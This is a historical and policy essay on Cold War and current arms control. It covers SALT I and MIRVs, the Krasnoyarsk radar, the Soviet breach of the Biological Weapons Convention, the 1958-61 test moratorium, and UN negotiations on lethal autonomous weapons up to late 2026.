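The American lead in MIRVs lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union tested them in 1973 and soon put them on a new generation of missiles. By November 1978 it had 576 ICBM launchers for MIRVed missiles and the United States had 550, according to figures agreed by both governments and published by FAS. The United States was still well ahead at sea, with 496 MIRVed submarine launchers to the Soviet Union's 128.

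Launcher counts understate the change on land. The American missiles carried three warheads each, about 1,650 in all, while the new Soviet types could carry four to ten. The largest, the SS-18, replaced the SS-9 in about 300 silos. With ten warheads on each SS-18, Moscow could aim nearly three warheads at every American ICBM silo using these missiles alone. The freeze had let Moscow keep its heavy missiles, and MIRVs made their size far more useful.

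The number of Soviet long-range warheads rose from between 2,000 and 3,000 in 1972 to about 10,000 at the end of the 1980s. The American total also grew to a similar level.

The Interim Agreement allowed all of this. It also left a large loophole, because the two sides never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The United States announced its own definition, which did not bind Moscow, and the Soviets later replaced many light missiles with the SS-19, which could carry several times the payload. Critics called this cheating. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Kissinger that both sides had agreed to allow "certain improvements" and that the Soviet MIRV was one.

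### Did SALT I help or hurt the United States?

American critics attacked the unequal ceilings from the start. Senator Henry Jackson won a resolution demanding equal numbers in future agreements, and by 1974 Kissinger was on the defensive over SALT I, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. That November, Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, agreed with Brezhnev to limit each side to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. This limit became the basis of a second treaty, SALT II, which the Senate never approved.

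Conservatives later argued that SALT I had also failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, published in 1979 to oppose SALT II, accused the Soviets of using the agreements to legitimize a buildup they had already begun. In *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021), Trachtenberg also doubts that such treaties moderated the buildup.

The critics are right about the warheads, but that doesn't prove the United States would have done better without the freeze. According to the May 1972 notes, the Soviets could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years without the agreement, which allowed 62. Limiting launchers mattered more once a missile could carry several warheads. Two hundred more ICBMs with six warheads each would have added 1,200 warheads, though nobody knows whether Moscow would have built the missiles.

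A better complaint is that Washington should have tried harder to stop MIRVs. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* argues that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a large buildup. Nixon and Kissinger had refused to ban all MIRV testing and deployment. In December 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. The official who wrote the 1972 notes had anticipated the criticism that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs but the Americans could not catch up in missile numbers.

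### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty let each country build new early-warning radars only on its borders, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could also guide interceptors defending the whole country. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

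Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. In a 2021 paper for the American defense think tank CSBA, Eric Edelman argues that such violations had to be corrected before the arms agreements that ended the Cold War were possible.

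The radar was a clear violation, but it is poor evidence that Moscow signed insincerely in 1972, since construction began years later. The radar filled a real gap in the Soviet warning system, and records that emerged after the Cold War suggest that officials avoided a legal site in the far north because building there would have cost much more. That looks more like opportunism than bad faith at the signing. The radar was also a bad way to prepare a secret breakout from the treaty, since no one could hide a building that size from satellites.

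The Americans detected the radar early enough, years before it could have operated. Getting Moscow to admit the violation took another six years, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout.

### Reagan's plan and the American withdrawal

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to protect the United States from missiles, partly with weapons in space. The ABM Treaty banned developing or testing space-based defenses. In 1985 Reagan's lawyers argued that this ban did not cover systems based on new technologies such as lasers. Burr notes that Americans who had negotiated the treaty sharply criticized this reading. Reagan's government declared the new reading legally correct but kept its tests within the older reading, which the Clinton administration formally restored.

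Moscow now used the treaty to hold back American technology. It offered to cut its offensive missiles if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for 15 to 20 years, according to Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it reduced the period to ten years. Reagan agreed on condition that both countries eliminate all their ballistic missiles, but not their bombers, by the end of that period. The Soviet Union refused. It had no air bases near the United States, so keeping bombers while eliminating missiles would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

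The proposed defenses weren't ready to deploy when Reagan left office. In the late 1990s, American officials worried more about small arsenals such as North Korea's. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit a limited defense, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002.

Maurer sees the withdrawal as the "natural culmination" of what advantage-seekers had planned in 1972, which was to hold back Soviet defenses while American research continued, then leave the treaty when the technology was ready. They were fairly open about this. Laird told the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would vigorously pursue ABM research and examine options for deployment. The American commitment to the treaty was not insincere, because the treaty permitted both research and withdrawal.

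But the plan did not work as its supporters had hoped, and the thirty-year delay in missile defense suited Moscow at least as well as Washington. According to the 1972 notes, a defense for missile silos would be ready to deploy when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but the United States never built one. Congress voted to close the only American ABM site in 1975, just as it became fully operational, while the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow. The system built after 2002 has a few dozen interceptors meant for a North Korean attack rather than a Soviet one.

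### Maurer's rules and their limits

Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, turns this history into advice for American negotiators:

1. Avoid limits on weapons in which the United States has a decisive lead.
2. Seek equal limits where it can compete but cannot dominate.
3. Accept a rival's lead in weapons the United States doesn't want to build, preferably in return for something more important.

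SALT I roughly fits these rules. The United States left MIRVs unrestricted, accepted equal ABM limits and let the Soviets keep more launchers. Laird thought America could dominate in missile defense, but without funding from Congress, the technical lead gave the United States little except bargaining power. Maurer therefore insists that a country needs a strong weapons program to get rivals to negotiate. He also expects the first rule to change over time, because a limit becomes more attractive as rivals catch up.

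A rival can follow the same rules. In December 1970, Moscow proposed restricting American missile defense without limiting its own buildup. In the final agreements, it limited the American system it feared, kept its heavy missiles and accepted a temporary American lead in MIRVs. If both sides refuse to limit their strengths, a treaty can cover only what neither badly wants to build, which makes it shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Maurer recognizes part of the problem in a memo described in NPEC's *Towards More Competitive Long Term Arms Control*, where he argues that "large, obvious asymmetries" make talks "all but impossible".

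Stability theorists also dispute that the ABM Treaty was mainly a way to get ahead. Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles. The treaty probably saved both countries from an expensive race to build ABM sites, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* offers a similar judgment. In a 2020 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the historian James Cameron emphasizes the superpowers' shared interest in preventing war. Both could benefit even though each also hoped to gain an edge.

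The stability argument is weaker for offensive weapons. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to get past Soviet defenses, but both countries kept adding warheads after the ABM Treaty limited those defenses. A ban on MIRVs in 1970 would have taken away the United States' clearest lead, but by 1980 a ban would probably have favored the United States, because the Soviet Union had larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

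## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet program

In April 1972, six weeks before SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons altogether. Satellites could not verify compliance. The Soviet Union was then starting the largest biological weapons program in history, and it denied the program's existence for the next twenty years.

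### A ban without inspectors

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective use. The ban also covers any equipment for using them as weapons. Members had to get rid of existing stocks within nine months of the treaty taking effect in March 1975.

Whether the convention bans work with dangerous germs depends on the work's purpose. Members may keep such germs to develop vaccines, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, so an inspector would have to judge what the staff meant to do with their product.

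The convention has no inspectors. Britain's original draft banned research and provided for on-site checks, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* records that France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

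The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and the United States had little reason to insist on them. A treaty without inspections was an acceptable risk if Soviet cheating could do little harm. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after his advisers concluded that the weapons had little military use. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

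Diplomats spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict much the same objection.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet program began in 1928 and was struggling by the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, claimed that the military command considered closing it (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

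Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, did much to rescue the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he seems to have realized that the Communist Party would pay for weapons sooner than for medicine. He supposedly said that offering the Central Committee ten drugs would get nothing, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists nearly all described him as the most influential person behind the program's expansion. His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program.

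According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved the program's expansion at the end of 1971. American and Soviet diplomats had submitted their agreed text of the convention that August. In April 1974, two years after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an agency that looked like part of the civilian drug and microbiology industry but took its orders from a directorate of the Ministry of Defense.

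Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the program, alongside facilities in the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, puts the staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight of the sites were reserve factories that could begin making thousands of tons of weapons material within a year of an order to prepare for war. The Soviet Union was thus continually violating the treaty while preparing to produce weapons on a much larger scale.

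The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program more secret than its nuclear weapons program, because nuclear weapons were legal. Zilinskas thinks only a few people even in the General Staff knew of the biological program when its leaders were planning its expansion.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military plant in the city, had failed to replace a filter on a vent. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned residents not to eat uninspected meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

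Rumors reached a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany that October. American analysts then reexamined satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near Compound 19. In 1980 the US government raised its suspicions publicly, and the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

American intelligence was right about the leak but could not prove it. The CIA consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who doubted its secondhand sources. The government's credibility suffered further when investigators failed to substantiate its claim that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States, where they described 96 cases and 64 deaths and attributed all the deaths to eating meat. Meselson told the Senate the next year that the evidence supported their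 account.

After the Soviet collapse, Russia let Meselson investigate in Sverdlovsk. He, Guillemin and colleagues interviewed families and read names on gravestones to work out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they could do this for 66 patients, including some survivors. Sixty had worked, lived or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages.

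Five of the patients lived and worked outside the area but had attended classes that began on Monday, April 2, at a neighboring army base. According to weather records, that Monday was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the strip. Bad meat could not explain this pattern of cases.

An official list used to compensate families has 68 names. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. Meselson still thought the leak might have been small enough to come from legal defensive research. American analysts disagreed, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

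The accident did not stop the program. The military moved production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan.

### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

The first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes before he fled to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

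That same month Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but not about the biological weapons program. Satellites had already photographed the radar, while a germ laboratory could still pass for something else. Internal papers published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry backed down.

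In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Shevardnadze's notes for a meeting with the American secretary of state that August read "We have no biological weapons." Western leaders and diplomats had raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Leitenberg found proof in Politburo papers that Mikhail Gorbachev knew the program was illegal and denied it anyway, although military officials were also lying to him about it.

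Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the military had deceived him. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush privately that the American accusations were correct. He banned the program by decree in April, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Alibek defected that year and provided more details. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, confirmed in September that banned work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992.

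Russia also told Britain and the United States that it had cut its military biology staff by half and the research budget by 30 percent, and promised them access to its sites. Western aid programs helped open and convert many of the civilian sites. The talks on military sites collapsed in 1996, and three Ministry of Defense institutes have stayed closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive work.

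### Did the treaty hold America back?

The Soviet signature on the convention is the best-documented insincere commitment of the Cold War. The leaders who approved the expansion of the secret weapons program at the end of 1971 signed the ban a few months later. They had therefore decided to cheat before they signed, whereas an opportunist would have waited to see whether cheating was worthwhile.

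The convention was a poor tool for slowing the United States, because Nixon had given up biological weapons more than two years before anyone signed it. The American military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

The negotiating record also counts against the idea. Until March 1971 Moscow opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons and wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. A combined ban would have constrained the United States far more, since it planned to keep its chemical arsenal as a deterrent. If the Soviet government had mainly wanted to weaken America, it would have had reason to hold out for the combined ban.

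The convention did make Nixon's decision harder to reverse. Ronald Reagan accused Moscow of violations throughout the 1980s but never restarted the American weapons program. He might not have wanted to anyway, since the military case for it was no stronger than in 1969.

Bans on biological weapons were certainly easier to enforce in the United States than in the Soviet Union. In 1975 a Senate committee held televised hearings on a CIA scientist who had kept about 11 grams of toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. No Soviet legislator or journalist could have exposed Biopreparat, and the outside world learned its scale only from a defector.

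Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get their credits and technology, while continuing large military programs. If the quotation is accurate, it suggests that Brezhnev saw détente as temporary, but it is not evidence that he expected the convention to restrain American biologists. Zilinskas attributes the Soviet program's expansion to other causes, including scientists' desire for funding, the military's habit of copying Western technology, fear of war with the United States or China, and a good chance of keeping the program secret.

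### What Moscow believed about the Americans

Some Soviet officials may have thought they were only doing what the Americans did. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on the subject had attended briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States still had an offensive program. The KGB usually said that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

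American intelligence had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons to mislead Soviet scientists. They carried on after Nixon's announcement, using a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The CIA and Nixon's National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by midyear. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) identifies one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans.

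It's unclear how much harm the deception did. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book Details Soviet Plans for Germ Warfare*, 2012). In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that it does not appear in the Central Committee papers, but those date from 1986 to 1992 and would not necessarily record what persuaded the leadership in 1971.

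Zilinskas believes senior intelligence officers probably knew the truth but did not always pass it on. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their own projects. Soviet agencies never identified a site for the supposed American program.

If Brezhnev did believe the Americans were cheating, he saw no American restraint to exploit, but he still signed a treaty that he meant to break. The false reports would then have harmed the United States in two ways, by giving Soviet hawks an argument and by undoing the reassurance that Nixon's decision should have provided. Destroying weapons is a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes, but it works only if the rival believes that the weapons are gone.

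### What the cheating gained and cost

The enormous program brought little military gain. Soviet aircraft could have used the weapons against Europe or China, but the delivery systems could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviets had put germs on intercontinental missiles. Moscow already had thousands of nuclear warheads for targets in the United States, and it could not use biological weapons as a deterrent while denying that it had them.

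Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners wanted weapons that no enemy had prepared for, to use against the survivors of a nuclear war or against China's larger population. None of the scientists interviewed had clearance to see war plans, so this is conjecture. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish the program's purpose or intended targets.

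The clearest beneficiaries were probably Ovchinnikov and his colleagues, whose laboratories got their funding. The program killed people in Sverdlovsk and took up years of work by tens of thousands of trained people. Gorbachev also had to lie about it to the Western leaders whose trust he needed, and American opponents of AI agreements still cite it.

Moscow gained little from cheating, but the risk of exposure was also low, so even a small gain could look worthwhile. Pasechnik defected ten years after the first reports from Sverdlovsk, and Moscow kept the program going for another two years after his defection.

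### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

A state can also take advantage of a pause without breaking a treaty. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. They had no signed agreement and no inspectors. In August 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

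The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled objecting when Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists in July 1961 to prepare for new nuclear tests. The Soviet government announced the decision on August 30 and exploded a bomb two days later. It conducted more than fifty tests by early November, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion humans have ever set off.

The Soviet Union prepared this breakout during a pause. It needed bombs, aircraft, instruments and trained crews for so many tests, and it had most of them ready before it told anyone.

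The United States resumed underground tests on September 15, but its large atmospheric series began only on April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test. The delay was partly President John F. Kennedy's choice. He was reluctant to add to the radioactive fallout, and he and the British prime minister first offered Moscow a ban on atmospheric tests. Planners also had to assemble a new military task force, because the one that had run the Pacific tests had broken up.

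In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. Good researchers want results, so they move to other work during a long pause, and legislators question why they are funding idle equipment. The Soviet government could order its scientists to stay and faced no such questions about funding.

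Khrushchev also knew when the pause would end, so he could have everything ready for one date, while the Americans would have had to stay ready all the time. A democracy planning its own surprise would have had some of the same advantage, but would have found the preparations harder to hide.

None of this shows that Khrushchev planned the breakout in 1958. The Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years, and by 1961 he was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin. He broke a public promise, using the French tests as an excuse, but Eisenhower had already withdrawn the American promise. On the American side, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly conducted a few dozen safety experiments from 1960, with nuclear yields smaller than that of a pound of TNT.

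At the United Nations, 87 countries had appealed to Moscow not to explode the 50-megaton bomb. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had produced substantial gains in weaponry, though not superiority. The United States responded with dozens of its own tests in 1962, and Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

When the three governments banned atmospheric tests in 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on an active program of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, better detection and the ability to resume atmospheric testing quickly. These safeguards reduced what Moscow could gain from another surprise, but they also kept the arms race going through underground testing.

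## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2018, China called for a treaty that would ban the use of autonomous weapons but, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, would let countries keep building them. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

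### How the Geneva talks work

A *lethal autonomous weapon* identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a scale devised by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", a person selects each target. With a human "on the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets, but a supervisor can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon is fully autonomous. The "on the loop" arrangement may not last, because faster weapons leave the supervisor less time to object, and a military that waits for the supervisor could lose the fight.

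Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons there in 2014 and handed the subject to a group of government experts in 2016. Representatives of 84 countries attended the April 2018 session, according to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

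The convention's members, which include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. The rule also lets a government call for a ban with little risk of being bound by one, because it can expect another member to block it. Its support therefore doesn't show whether it would have signed.

### China's five conditions

In 2016 China supported a binding agreement and pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. Its position paper of April 2018 no longer included this support, but a few days later its delegation called for a ban, which it stressed was "limited to use only". Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, pointed out the discrepancy between the paper and the delegation's call in an article for Lawfare.

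The paper also defined the weapons by five features, listed in *China's position on autonomous weapons*. A weapon had to have all of them to count:

1. **Lethality:** it carries a large enough payload to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
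5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its own abilities.

Hardly anything that a military owns or plans to buy has all five.

| System | What it does | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships | Detects and shoots at incoming missiles | The crew can switch it off, it fires only at certain objects, and it doesn't learn |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s | Circles an area and dives onto radar transmitters | It attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
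| Swarm of attack drones with a recall signal | Divides targets among its members | An operator can stop it |
| Targeting software | Recommends targets to commanders | It has no payload, and people decide whether to strike |
| Antipersonnel landmine | Explodes when somebody steps on it | It doesn't learn |

The landmine comes closest to fitting the category, although it contains no computer. Adding an off switch would take almost any other weapon out of the category.

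Few commanders would want a weapon that had all five features, since it might kill their own troops and they couldn't call it back. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A treaty on these terms would have been shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it would have required little change from what states would have done without it.

China later divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Its 2022 paper to the UN reused the 2018 conditions to describe the unacceptable kind, including that nobody could stop the weapon.

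Even with a broader definition, a ban on use alone would not prevent breakout. A country could legally build thousands of drones that ask an operator for permission to fire, then remove that step with a software update when a war began. A drone's wreckage would rarely show whether a person had chosen its target, so the probability of detecting a violation would also be low.

### Kania's reading and some kinder ones

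Kania called China's approach *strategic ambiguity*. China could appear to favor restraint, while the narrow definition and the exemption for development left its own programs unrestricted. Kania (2020) found in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the Chinese military and defense industry were investing significantly in robotics, swarms and other uses of AI, though it was hard to judge how sophisticated the results were.

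But narrow definitions were common in 2018. The official summary of that April's session (UN, 2018) mentions four broad approaches to describing the weapons. British military doctrine at the time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. China may simply have been defending its interests in an unsettled debate.

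Banning use without banning development has precedents in the 1925 gas protocol and the protocol on blinding lasers, though the laser protocol also banned transfers. This may be the more honest choice for AI because civilian and military research overlap so much. China (2025) describes its approach to military AI as consistently "responsible and constructive", though most governments would describe their own approach the same way.

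The available evidence fits either reading, since no internal Chinese documents on the 2018 decision are public. But the proposal was a poor way to slow the United States, because a definition that exempts Chinese swarms also exempts American ones. If Beijing had mainly wanted to hold back the Pentagon, it would have had reason to propose a broad ban and rely on American lawyers, journalists and legislators to enforce it. China's definition was nearly the opposite of a joker, a clause written to be refused, because its rivals could have accepted it while giving up very little.

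A vague treaty might still have slowed the United States more than China, because each country would have enforced its own interpretation. American campaigners might have persuaded Congress to read the treaty far more broadly than China's military would. This is speculative, since no such treaty was written.

### What Russia and the United States wanted

Russia has been more direct, arguing that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper, it insisted that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its war in Ukraine has given it a strong military reason to avoid new limits on these weapons. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, which makes a drone that can finish an attack by itself much more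 valuable. By refusing new rules, Russia at least avoids making a false promise that another country might rely on.

The United States also opposed a treaty. In 2018 it submitted a paper on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology, arguing that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, lists the paper among the session's documents. In February 2023 Washington offered an alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Countries that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

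The declaration isn't binding and bans no weapon. Much of it repeats what the Pentagon had required since 2012 under a directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So the United States gave up very little, while a country without similar testing ranges and military lawyers would have had to acquire them to comply. A Chinese official could call the declaration lopsided, but it is a weak limit because a country that ignores it faces no penalty.

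Six months after the declaration, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. In a war over Taiwan, American drones would operate far from home under heavy jamming, so a strict ban on weapons without a human in the loop might have hurt the United States more than China. The American preference for voluntary rules protected Replicator, much as China's definition protected its swarms.

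### Votes and summits

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have repeatedly asked for rules on autonomous weapons. The first resolution on the subject passed the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023 by 164 votes to 5. According to UN records, Russia and India were among the five that voted against it, and China and Israel were among the eight that abstained. The United States voted in favor. The resolution asked only for governments' views and a report from the secretary-general.

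In 2024 the committee approved a second resolution, which set up talks in New York open to every country, by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). A third, in November 2025, called on the Geneva group to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The committee approved it by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and the full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026 the committee passed another with 163 votes in favor (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

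None of these resolutions is binding, but the votes show how the American position hardened under President Trump. In late 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a broader resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. The UN lists the five votes against as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which the committee had approved by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

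REAIM, a separate series of summits on military AI, has lost the support of the two leading countries, the United States and China. Both supported the vague call to action that came out of the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of twenty principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

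### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks seemed to be making progress in September 2026, when the expert group adopted a final report on three years of work. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a definition of the weapons and a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The members then met from November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating.

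A clear majority wanted a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted one within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed what happened to the text. Løvold favors a treaty, but the account is specific about times and wording:

- On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.
- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
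- On Friday, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. The treaty's supporters gave ground through the night.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

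The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This is an old and effective bargaining position because the other delegates can't argue directly with the officials in Moscow who issue the instructions.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write its text, and the members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called this a "significant step forward". A binding protocol would need the consent of the countries that weakened the mandate, but Reuters' *Israel, Russia, US oppose UN members talks about regulating 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes a diplomat who thought one was still possible.

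Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and JURIST and Løvold put most of the blame on Russia and the United States. None of them names China as an obstacle. But China had no need to object when two other powers were ready to block a treaty, so its silence is weak evidence of what it would have signed.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

No country appears to have given up an autonomous weapon because of the Geneva talks. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that such weapons, particularly drones, are spreading in Ukraine, the Middle East and civil wars in Africa. The obstacles holding governments back are mostly practical. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, judged that technical and operational problems would keep the fully autonomous weapons planned for Taiwan's defense from being ready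 for at least five years. It also expected senior American officials to limit the use of such weapons against a blockade of the island, since a machine that behaved unpredictably could escalate the crisis.

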